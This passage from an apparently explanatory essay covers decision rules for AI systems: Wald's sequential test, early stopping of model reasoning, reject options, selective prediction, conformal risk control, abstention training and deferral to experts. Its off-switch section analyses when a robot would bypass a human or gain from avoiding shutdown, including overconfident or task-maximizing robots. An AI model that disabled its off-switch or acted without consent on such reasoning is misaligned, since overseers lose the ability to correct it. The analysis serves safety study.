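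The boundaries follow from the error rates that the tester will tolerate. Let α be the tolerated chance of calling a false claim true, and β the tolerated chance of calling a true claim false. Consider all the sequences of results that end at the upper boundary. Each of them is about A times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Their total probability is 1 − β if the claim is true and α if it is false, so 1 − β = A × α. The same reasoning at the lower boundary gives β = B × (1 − α). Therefore:

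A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 10%, A is 18 and B is about 0.105. One more positive result than negative gives a ratio of only 9, so the tester needs a lead of two, which gives 81. A lead of one negative result gives 0.111, just above the lower boundary, so the tester needs a lead of two there as well. This rule takes 2.4 tests on average and is wrong 1.2% of the time. Running exactly three tests and going with the majority takes longer and is wrong 2.8% of the time.

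Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests whose two error rates are no higher than its own, both when the claim is true and when it is false.

The test and the Bellman equation lead to the same kind of rule. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, so a boundary on the ratio is also a boundary on confidence. In the 70% example, the best stopping levels correspond to ratios of 81 and 1/729. QuantEcon notes that Wald and Wolfowitz used this link in their proof. They showed that every test of Wald's type is the best rule for some choice of losses and some cost per observation.

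The usual boundaries are flawed because their derivation assumes that the ratio lands exactly on A or B, but in the example it jumps from 9 to 81, far past 18. Because of this overshoot, the rule makes a mistake only 1.2% of the time, although the tester would have accepted 5% or 10%. In a simulation by QuantEcon with the same targets, the error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. Error rates below the targets can mean that the tester collected more evidence than necessary.

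The usual boundaries can also let one of the two error rates exceed its limit. They guarantee only that the two rates add up to no more than α + β, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. Setting the boundaries at 1/α and β instead keeps both rates within their limits but may require more observations. To address this, Fischer and Ramdas increase each observation's effect on the ratio as much as possible while capping the ratio at the boundary. Their test never stops later than the one with boundaries at 1/α and β. In their simulations, it also needed fewer observations than the test with the usual boundaries.

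Wald and Wolfowitz's result applies to independent observations and two precisely stated hypotheses. Few questions put to an AI system meet these conditions. If the two witnesses at the harbour talked to each other before giving their accounts, multiplying the ratio once for each of them counts much of their evidence twice, and the system will stop too early.

### Deadlines and expiring options

A deadline makes it worth stopping at lower confidence. In the example with three tests, a system that is 95% confident should continue if it can run two more tests and stop if it can run only one. Options can also disappear before the deadline. A house seller who rejects an offer may not be able to accept it later.

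In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study decisions in which information improves while options run out. They build on the Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. Their "maturing" version divides time into stages, and each new stage reveals more information and permanently closes at least one option. At any stage, some actions are about to expire and the others will remain available in the next. For the editor at noon, naming the cause on the printed front page might expire at one o'clock, while publishing a story on the website will still be possible the next day.

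To see whether a persistent action should wait, Liu and colleagues compare three plans. The editor could publish the best web story now. She could choose the story now but publish it tomorrow. Or she could read the investigators' report and then choose. The information gain is how much better the third plan is than the second, since both publish tomorrow and only one uses the report. The delay cost is a limit on how much any given story would lose by coming out tomorrow instead of today. Waiting then improves on publishing now by at least:

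information gain − delay cost

In the original harbour example, at 60% confidence, this again means waiting if the delay loses less than 1 point. Separating the two parts helps when a designer can put a limit on the loss from delay but does not know exactly how much better the later decision will be.

Liu and colleagues then prove their Expiring-Actions-First Principle. If the delay cost is no greater than the information gain, the agent can find a best current decision by looking only at the expiring actions, which include ending the stage. The editor should therefore decide what goes on the front page, which may well mean leaving the cause out, and leave the web story until the report arrives. The principle concerns which decision to make first and does not require the agent to use an option just because it is about to disappear.

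Waiting may still be better when the delay cost exceeds the information gain, because the delay cost is a worst case over all the persistent actions. In a second theorem for this situation, the agent considers all the expiring actions, but only those persistent actions that are worth more now than the best expiring one.

The experiments test whether this division helps agents learn. In one, a simulated shop orders stock on Mondays and Thursdays. A cheap supplier takes orders only on Monday, before a better demand forecast arrives, and a more expensive one takes orders on both days. All the goods arrive the following Monday, so waiting until Thursday to order from the expensive supplier has no disadvantage. Liu and colleagues used the same algorithm to train two kinds of agent by trial and error. One could order from either supplier on Monday, and the other had to wait until Thursday to order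 from the expensive one. The restricted agent's average return was 132.5 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 57 to 213.

Most of this kind of gain seems to come from having fewer options to learn about. When Liu and colleagues added a surcharge of 1 per unit for late orders from the expensive supplier and made less stock available from the cheap one, always waiting became slightly worse in theory, by an average of 2.6 points. The trained agent that always waited still beat the unrestricted one by 209.9 points. In a second simulation, agents moved cash between five accounts as some transfer routes closed and forecasts improved. The restriction raised the trained agent's average return from −552 to −434, and it also helped an agent that chose at random. But a planning program that solved an optimization problem at each step made the same transfers with and without the restriction, and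 its return of −330 was the highest. With five accounts, then, the restriction helped only the agents that planned badly, though with ten accounts the planning program also gained about 10 points.

The surcharge experiment also tested the second theorem. Exact calculations showed that ordering early from the expensive supplier is sometimes best when the surcharge is above about 0.54. An agent that kept such early orders available whenever the model could not rule them out did worse than the always-wait agent at surcharges of 0 and 0.5 but better at 1, and its lead grew to 22 points at 3. Telling a system to wait whenever it can will therefore work well only while waiting is cheap.

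Liu and several coauthors work at the payments company Ant International. They also tested the method on records from a real system with 27 accounts and hourly decisions. Over 94 business days, it would have produced 8.25% more net income a day than the company's existing process. The test used a complete controller with its own search procedure, so it does not show how much the principle contributed.

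### Abandoning a line of reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. Like another test, each step uses computing time and may bring the model closer to an answer, but it may also extend a mistaken line of reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ask when a system should give up on an attempt partway through.

In their scheme, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and giving up earns a fixed amount between 0 and 1. This amount is the value of the fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person or a stronger model. It corresponds to t in the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, so with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer it would be 0.75. After each token (a word or part of a word), the system estimates the probability that the current attempt will end in a right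 answer, and it stops as soon as this estimate falls below the value of the fallback.

Davidov and colleagues prove several results about this rule, on the assumption that the estimates are exactly right.

- The rule never scores worse on average than always finishing, and it scores better if it ever has reason to stop.
- It never scores worse than a rule that uses the same estimate once, before the model starts writing, and then lets the attempt run.
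- It never scores worse than a single check at a fixed later point, provided that an attempt whose chance of success has already fallen below the fallback cannot recover by that point.
- It is the best possible rule if the underlying model already produces the best answers possible, which no real model does.

The condition about recovery matters because models sometimes notice their own mistakes. Suppose success is worth 1, the fallback is worth 0.5, and an attempt has a 40% chance of success. Under the rule, the system stops and gets 0.5. But suppose the next few lines will show whether the model has caught an error. Half the time it has, and the chance of success rises to 80%. Otherwise the chance of success falls to zero, and the system can still use the fallback. Waiting for those lines has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The rule misses this gain because it compares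 the fallback with the value of finishing the attempt whatever happens. The Bellman equation would also include the option to give up later. Davidov and colleagues call the expected loss from such cases the "recovery surplus".

Their scoring scheme also doesn't penalize computing time. Good's theorem implies that if computing time really didn't matter, a system with accurate estimates could let every attempt run to the end before deciding whether to use the answer, and would never score worse. The practical case for stopping early therefore depends on the computing time it saves.

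Davidov and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the chance of success from the language model's internal state at each token. The training data were finished attempts labelled right or wrong. They tested the rule on two small models, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, with grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. They compared it with alternatives that included asking the model whether it could answer correctly, and reading its internal state only once, before it started writing or at a fixed point soon afterwards.

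The rule did better than the alternatives at every rate of giving up, and the difference was largest on the competition problems. When each method gave up on 90% of the problems, these were the accuracies on the remaining 10%:

| Model | Accuracy on all problems without giving up | Best alternative | Davidov and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

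The rule raises accuracy but reduces the number of correct answers. Out of 1,000 competition problems, Phi-3 would solve about 160 if it finished every attempt. Under the rule it answers 100 and gets 64 right, so the rule loses nearly 100 correct answers and avoids about 800 wrong ones. That is a good tradeoff if mistakes have serious consequences, but a poor one if someone can easily check the answers.

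On average, the system gave up during the first half of an attempt. When it gave up on 10% of problems, it saved 63–86% as much text as deciding before the model started writing would have saved. When it gave up on 90%, the figure rose to 92–95%. The small network also worked well on competition problems after training only on grade-school ones.

These tests show mainly that the network can rank attempts from more to less promising. Davidov and colleagues needed only that ranking, because they set the stopping level to produce a chosen rate of giving up. A designer who sets the fallback at 0.75 because a mistake loses 3 points also needs accurate probabilities, and Davidov and colleagues found that the network's probabilities could be more accurate. They also suggest letting the value of the fallback vary, since it may be worth finishing a nearly solved problem even at moderate confidence.

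### Stopping when the question lacks information

An attempt can also fail because the question lacks necessary information. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to detect this from the model's written reasoning. They compared reasoning about ordinary maths problems with reasoning about versions with a necessary fact removed, and listed 102 expressions that signal missing information, such as "impossible to determine". Their method counts these expressions as the model writes.

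One of their two stopping rules works as follows.

1. Run the model on a set of answerable questions.
2. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of listed expressions so far by the number of tokens so far.
3. Record the highest value that each piece of reasoning reaches.
4. Set the limit so that only a small share of these highest values, such as 5%, exceed it.
5. On a new question, stop the model if its value goes above the limit.

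If the new question is answerable and comes from the same source as the earlier ones, the chance of stopping it by mistake is at most 5%. Checking many times does not raise that chance, because the limit is based on the highest value in each complete piece of reasoning. The designer chooses this tolerated error rate in advance, as with Wald's α. The method has no equivalent of Wald's β, so it does not guarantee how many defective questions it will catch.

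Xie and colleagues tested the rule on four sets of maths problems with 12 reasoning models. It stopped the models on 49–75% of the questions with missing or faulty information and on 3–6% of the answerable ones. On the defective questions, it cut the text the models wrote by 41–70%. Their other rule, which looks for expressions arriving faster than usual, made fewer false stops but caught slightly fewer defective questions. Telling the models to answer only if they were confident had almost no effect on most of the sets.

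They also tried a method that reads a model's internal state, like Davidov and colleagues' method, but to detect defective questions. It caught more of them than the rule based on expressions. But on the two sets least like its training data, it also stopped two 14-billion-parameter models on 31–41% of answerable questions, compared with 3–6% for the rule. Davidov and colleagues' network performed well when the problem set changed, but they tested it on only two sets, both of them maths. A designer who relies on internal states should therefore check for false stops on the kinds of question users will ask.

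Counting expressions can't detect a problem that never appears in the model's reasoning, and it misses reasoning that ends before the first check at 250 tokens. Such short reasoning was common in the set where the method caught only 49% of defective questions.

The two methods also call for different next steps. Davidov and colleagues' rule stops when the model is likely to fail. If the problem is just too hard for that model, a stronger one may succeed. Xie and colleagues' rule stops when the question seems to be missing a detail. A stronger model wouldn't have that detail either, so the system should ask the user for it and resume when they reply.

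## Withholding an answer or passing the question on

A system can run out of evidence worth gathering. The user may not reply, or another search may lower the system's score more than the results would raise it. The system then has to give its best answer, withhold it, or pass the question to someone else.

### Chow's reject rule

The standard rule for withholding comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. In papers of 1957 and 1970, Chow let a machine reject a character instead of guessing at it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the aim as the lowest expected loss, counting both mistakes and rejections. Let a right answer lose nothing, a mistake lose 1 and a rejection lose d. If the most probable answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The machine should therefore reject when

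1 − p > d

This is equivalent to the confidence threshold, and a threshold of 75% corresponds to d = 1/4. Chow's version also works for questions with many possible answers, because the machine only has to check the probability of the most likely one.

The later of the two papers, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also shows how to work out the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose lowering d from 25% to 24% makes the machine reject another 2% of characters. The machine had a 24–25% chance of misreading each of these, so the change prevents mistakes on about 0.5% of all characters. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without anyone having to check the answers.

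Both results depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A machine that is overconfident whenever it reads an 8, for example, could use a higher threshold for 8s.

### Coverage and selective risk

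Designers often cannot say how much worse a mistake is than silence, so they cannot set d. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed a framework that does not require it, selective prediction. A predictor produces an answer to every question, and a selector decides whether to release it, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = answers released / questions asked

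selective risk = wrong answers released / answers released

Suppose a system answers ten questions, six of them correctly. The table sorts the answers by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system releases that answer and all those above it.

| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 94% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | Yes | 30% | 0% |
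| 86% | No | 40% | 25% |
| 81% | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| 74% | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| 66% | No | 70% | 29% |
| 58% | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 45% | No | 90% | 33% |
| 31% | No | 100% | 40% |

At a threshold of 75%, the system releases five answers, one of which is wrong. Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve, which shows the designer the effect of each threshold. The curve mostly rises, but it dips whenever lowering the threshold adds a correct answer.

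The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Here it is 0.19, and lower is better. A perfect confidence score would rank all six right answers above the four wrong ones, giving an AURC of 0.11. A random confidence score would give an AURC of 0.40 on average.

AURC depends on both accuracy and the confidence score. A system that got eight of the ten questions right and ranked its answers at random would average 0.20, almost the same as the system in the example. To judge the score alone, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 24 such pairs and the right answer ranks higher in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

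### Where the confidence score comes from

A classifier with a fixed list of answers gives each one a probability. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, crediting Chow, that if those probabilities are calibrated, the largest is the best possible confidence score. But a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so it assigns probabilities to wordings rather than answers. Researchers still have several ways to get a confidence score from it.

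- They can use token probabilities. The model computes a probability for each token as it writes, and the score can be the total for the answer, the average, or the figure for the first token alone.
- They can ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a refinement of this, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as the same.
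- They can have the model check itself. It either states its confidence as a number or reads its own answer and judges whether it is true. In the second case, the score is the probability that the model gives to "True".
- They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and predicts whether the answer is right. This requires examples with known answers.

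No method is best in every setting. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models of 7–8 billion parameters on factual questions. A score from the first token had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among several sampled answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. The first-token score also takes much less computing time because it needs only one answer.

A model's stated confidence can be nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave 97.7% of its answers top confidence, although only 57% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. A score from its token probabilities reached 0.701. Probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, and the best one used activations from a middle layer.

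Agreement between samples is an unreliable sign of accuracy when a model keeps making the same mistake. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, drew 20 answers per question from the model Qwen3-4B. On medical exam questions, the model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and when they didn't all agree, the level of agreement barely predicted accuracy. Agreement did help predict accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

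The choice of metric can also change the ranking. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement between samples correlated more strongly with correctness than stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence had the better AURC (0.30 against 0.44). Fifty questions are too few to settle which is better. On 50 competition maths problems, where the model got very few right, every score was weak.

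Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, examined self-checking on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. These are some of the AUROC figures:

| Test and model | Average token probability | Total token probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
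| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On the science questions, if at most 10% of its released answers could be wrong, Qwen-7B could release 46% of its answers with the self-check, 33% with total token probability and 1% with the average. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's self-check was worse than chance, so a threshold on it would tend to release wrong answers and withhold right ones. Phalod suggests that a model's self-check may catch shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. This could happen if the same misconception produces both the answer and the check, but the two tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

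A confidence score can also be based on the evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into the conditions it depends on, and a separate model rates how strongly the available sentences support or contradict each one. The score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition. Withholding low-scoring answers reduced errors considerably while the system still answered a moderate share of questions. But because the score uses only the largest gap, it can be high when one condition is well supported and there is no evidence about the others.

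### Guaranteeing an error rate

A score can rank answers well without showing how many of the released answers will be wrong. A designer can find out with a held-out set of questions that have known answers and were not used in training. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that use such a set to give a guarantee about the error rate. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) describe a common version in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. For example, a designer might want at most 10% of released answers to be wrong, and accept a 5% chance that the chosen threshold will break this limit.

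1. Run the system on the held-out questions, and record each answer's confidence and whether it is right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the answers above it and the mistakes among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given those counts. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the true rate were any higher, so few mistakes would turn up less than 5% of the time.
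4. Choose the lowest threshold for which this bound is 10% or less.

With 100 answers above the threshold, at most 4 mistakes are acceptable. Having fewer than 29 answers is not enough, even if all of them are correct.

The method works with any model and any confidence score, but it assumes the held-out questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source under the same conditions. Changing the prompt can break this assumption. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt and then switched to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

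The dips in the risk–coverage curve are a problem for standard conformal risk control. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the method requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The error rate among released answers can rise or fall, since each extra answer may be right or wrong. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that in such cases the average loss can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as the held-out set grows and rises only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds tried. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also gives guarantees for such losses and treats selective prediction as one of the most important uses. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) covers errors of degree, such as how far an AI-written report is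 from an expert's.

In the results of Salem and colleagues, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9–11% of trials even without any change in the questions, although the designer had accepted this in only 5% of trials. They attribute the excess to the small held-out set of about 586 questions. Another likely cause is that the method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which gives it many chances to pass by luck. Chance variation in the test questions probably contributed too.

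The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. Suppose a system releases answers to 900 easy questions, of which 4% are wrong, and 100 hard ones, of which 40% are wrong. That makes 76 mistakes in 1,000 answers, which is below the 10% limit, but anyone who asks hard questions gets a wrong answer 40% of the time.

Even the average error rate can rise above the limit if hard questions become more common. When Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. They had identified hard questions by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the problem. But when they used another model's confidence instead, error rates still exceeded the limit in 31–39% of trials across three models.

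Setting separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced these failures to zero for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and to 11% for Gemma-3-4B. A stricter method, which aims to protect every group at once, had no failures for Qwen3-4B in 500 ordinary trials, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. With Gemma-3-4B, it released only 8% of answers. Designers therefore need to check coverage as well as errors, because a system can meet any limit on errors by answering almost nothing.

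### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to output "I don't know". One such method, TruthRL, rewards a right answer with 1 point, an abstention with 0 and a mistake with −1. To compare a model trained this way with an ordinary model that uses a threshold, researchers need to have both answer the same share of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer mistakes and the second gives more right answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

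At a fixed coverage c, they split the selective risk into parts:

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

- r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything.
- G_ans measures better answering. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrects minus the number of right ones it spoils, divided by the number of answers given.
- G_dis measures better abstaining. It is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

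In the ten-question example, r₀ is 0.4. At 50% coverage, three of the five withheld answers are wrong, so G_dis is 0.6. A threshold leaves the answers unchanged, so G_ans is 0. The selective risk is 0.8 − 0 − 0.6 = 0.2, as in the table. If training also corrected the one wrong answer the system released, G_ans would be 0.2 and the risk would be zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7–8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. TruthRL made fewer mistakes than the original models with a confidence threshold when both answered the same share of questions. It was better at choosing when to abstain than a threshold on token probability, and about as good as one on semantic entropy. On average, the original model would have got 84% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong, compared with 59% for the token probability threshold and 85% for the semantic entropy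 threshold. The rest of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. For every 100 questions it answered, it corrected about five more of the original model's answers than it made wrong.

They then trained the original models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and added a threshold on a probe's score. Each row below gives average error rates at the abstention-trained model's coverage.

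| Abstention training method | Abstention-trained model | Original model with a threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The lead over TruthRL is small and comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average. The threshold's clearer advantage is the control it gives a designer, who can move it at any time. In contrast, retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

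As a side effect, accuracy training often made Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities, semantic entropy and self-checks worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

### Handing the question over

Withholding an answer leaves the user with nothing, and an expert may be able to do better. The aim of "learning to defer", which Madras and colleagues introduced and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed in 2020, is to predict when. In its simplest form, with a loss of 1 for any mistake, the system should hand a question over when

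expert's probability of error + expert's fee < system's probability of error

The expert's total on the left plays the role of d in Chow's rule, except that it varies from question to question.

Suppose the system has a 30% chance of being wrong about the harbour valve. One engineer has a 10% chance of error and charges a fee equivalent to 0.05. Her total of 0.15 is lower than the system's 0.30, so the system should pass the question to her. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) also let the system choose what information to send with the question. A second engineer charges the same fee and has a 20% chance of error, for a total of 0.25. But if a maintenance record with a fee of 0.03 would cut his chance of error to 5%, his total falls to 0.13 and he becomes the better choice. A system that ranks the experts before choosing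 the documents would still pick the first engineer.

### When experts are busy

Handing a question to an expert incurs a fee and makes other questions wait. Saketos and colleagues model this as a queue. In each round, the system incurs a loss for every question already waiting. It also pays the expert's fee if it hands over the new question, or incurs a further loss if it answers wrongly itself. Experts in this model are always right. Under the best rule, the system compares its chance of error with the fee plus all the extra waiting the handover would cause, now and later. The longer the queue, the higher the chance of error must be for a handover to be worthwhile.

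In their experiments, a mistake loses 1, the fee for a handover is 0.25, and each waiting question loses 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. Without a queue, the system should hand over any question on which its accuracy is below 75%. With a queue, the threshold for the last question of the day is 69% by their formulas if nobody is waiting and 35% if four others are. Thresholds are even lower earlier in the day, because a handover may also delay later questions.

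The system also has to learn how accurate it is, but it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews the question. If it starts out overestimating its accuracy on some type of question, it stops passing those questions on and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy until enough reviews have come back. On the medical questions, where agreement between samples was a poor guide to accuracy, a rule that used the agreement score without adjustment had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of their best version. On maths problems, where the score was more accurate, the same rule was competitive with their main algorithm.

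### An expert's reply as evidence

After a handover, the expert's answer is normally final. But a system that keeps the question can treat the expert's reply as more evidence, like a test result. An expert who is right 90% of the time works like the 90% test. If she rejects the claim that the system considered 70% likely to be true, the claim is 79% likely to be false, assuming her errors are independent of the system's evidence. If the system instead adopted her verdict with 90% confidence, it would ignore what it already knew.

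This also makes some inaccurate experts worth asking. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts might not be worth paying for unchanged, but subtracting the usual error makes them useful. Their algorithm learns such a correction for each expert while it learns which experts to pay. In tests on one simulated and three weather-based series, the algorithm had a lower total of squared error and fees than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. Its total was 4.49 on temperatures in Melbourne, against 4.61 for the best alternative, and 3.73 on a series from Jena, against 4.02. Raising the Jena fees fiftyfold cut the share of forecasts for which it consulted an expert from 96% to 0.1%.

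The algorithm learns the true temperature after every forecast, whether or not it paid an expert. Many questions never get such a check. An editor who publishes the wrong cause of an oil spill may not hear about the error for months, and until then the system cannot learn how far to trust the engineer who supplied the explanation.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar comparison to ask when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. A robot whose only objective is to benefit a human is considering an action, but it is unsure of the action's value to the human, U. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

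Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows the action's value and decides rationally, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by its own objective if it leaves the switch working. In general, with E for the average over the robot's uncertainty:

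E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This is Good's theorem again, with the human's decision as the free evidence.

The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain that the action is good, because the human's decision then gives it no new information. It also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, letting the human decide is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% confident in the action, e has to be below 5%. In this example, letting the human decide is better only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot, which is the handover rule with no fee. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but that if the human's rationality is limited, the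 robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The argument also depends on the robot aiming to maximize the human's utility, the objective stated in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot built to finish as many tasks as possible gains no useful information from the human's judgement, and being switched off can only lower its score.

Even a robot with the right objective will act without asking people if it is overconfident. Suppose it is 99% confident in actions that are good only 60% of the time. A good action earns 10 points, a bad one loses 10, and a blocked one scores 0. The robot won't ask anyone it expects to be wrong more than 1% of the time. If the human is actually wrong 10% of the time, the robot averages 2 points per action by acting alone, but would average 5 by letting the human decide.

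## Questions that more evidence may not settle

In the harbour example, the investigators' report would show whether the system's answer was right, but no report will show whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end her life, or how much a hen's suffering matters. People who accept the same facts still disagree about such questions and about what would prove either side wrong. A system that puts off answering one of them can't say what evidence it is waiting for or when it will return to the question.

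Some questions only look like this. Before a system treats a question as open, it should check that nobody has settled it.

### Questions that have closed

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At 17:18 UTC that day, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) reported that no independent mathematician had publicly validated the files. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that less than two hours later, a checking program written independently of Lean's own accepted the full proof. The Lean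 and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

The right response to "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" changed twice in three days. On 19 November, the right response was that nobody knew. On the afternoon of the 20th, a system could have deferred in the full sense, by listing the checks still to run and promising an answer when they finished. From the 21st, the answer was yes. A language model whose training data end before then will still call the problem open unless it searches, so it should give a date whenever it calls a question open.

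Ethics has no test comparable to the one used to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That certification applied four criteria from a blog post published eight days before the proof: the code had to state the real Riemann hypothesis, it had to compile, it had to prove exactly that statement, and independent programs had to accept the steps.

Parts of a moral question can still be tested. Whether legal assisted dying leads relatives to pressure patients is a factual question, and a system can defer on it until a study comes out. But the study won't settle whether a small amount of such pressure is acceptable for the sake of other patients' freedom.

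### Clifford's rule and James's reply

Two nineteenth-century writers disagreed about what to do with questions that evidence does not settle. W. K. Clifford, a British mathematician, addressed the Metaphysical Society in 1876 on the ethics of belief. In *Clifford, William Kingdon*, Oliveira describes Clifford's rule as a moral version of evidentialism, roughly the view that people should believe only what their evidence supports.

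Clifford, in *The Scientific Basis of Morals, and Other Essays*, begins with a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts that she is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that she has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board, until he sincerely believes she is safe. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford then extends the verdict to every belief, however trivial, saying it is wrong "always, everywhere and for any one" to believe something on insufficient evidence. He argues that even a harmless unsupported belief makes the believer more credulous, and that beliefs spread to other people. He adds that someone too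 busy to study a question should also have no time to believe an answer to it.

The American philosopher William James thought this rule too strict for some choices. In *The Will to Believe*, he calls a choice between two hypotheses an "option", and he calls an option "genuine" if it has three properties.

- It is live: both hypotheses seem possible to the person choosing.
- It is forced: there is no way to avoid choosing. "Call my theory true or call it false" is not forced, because the listener can decline to judge it.
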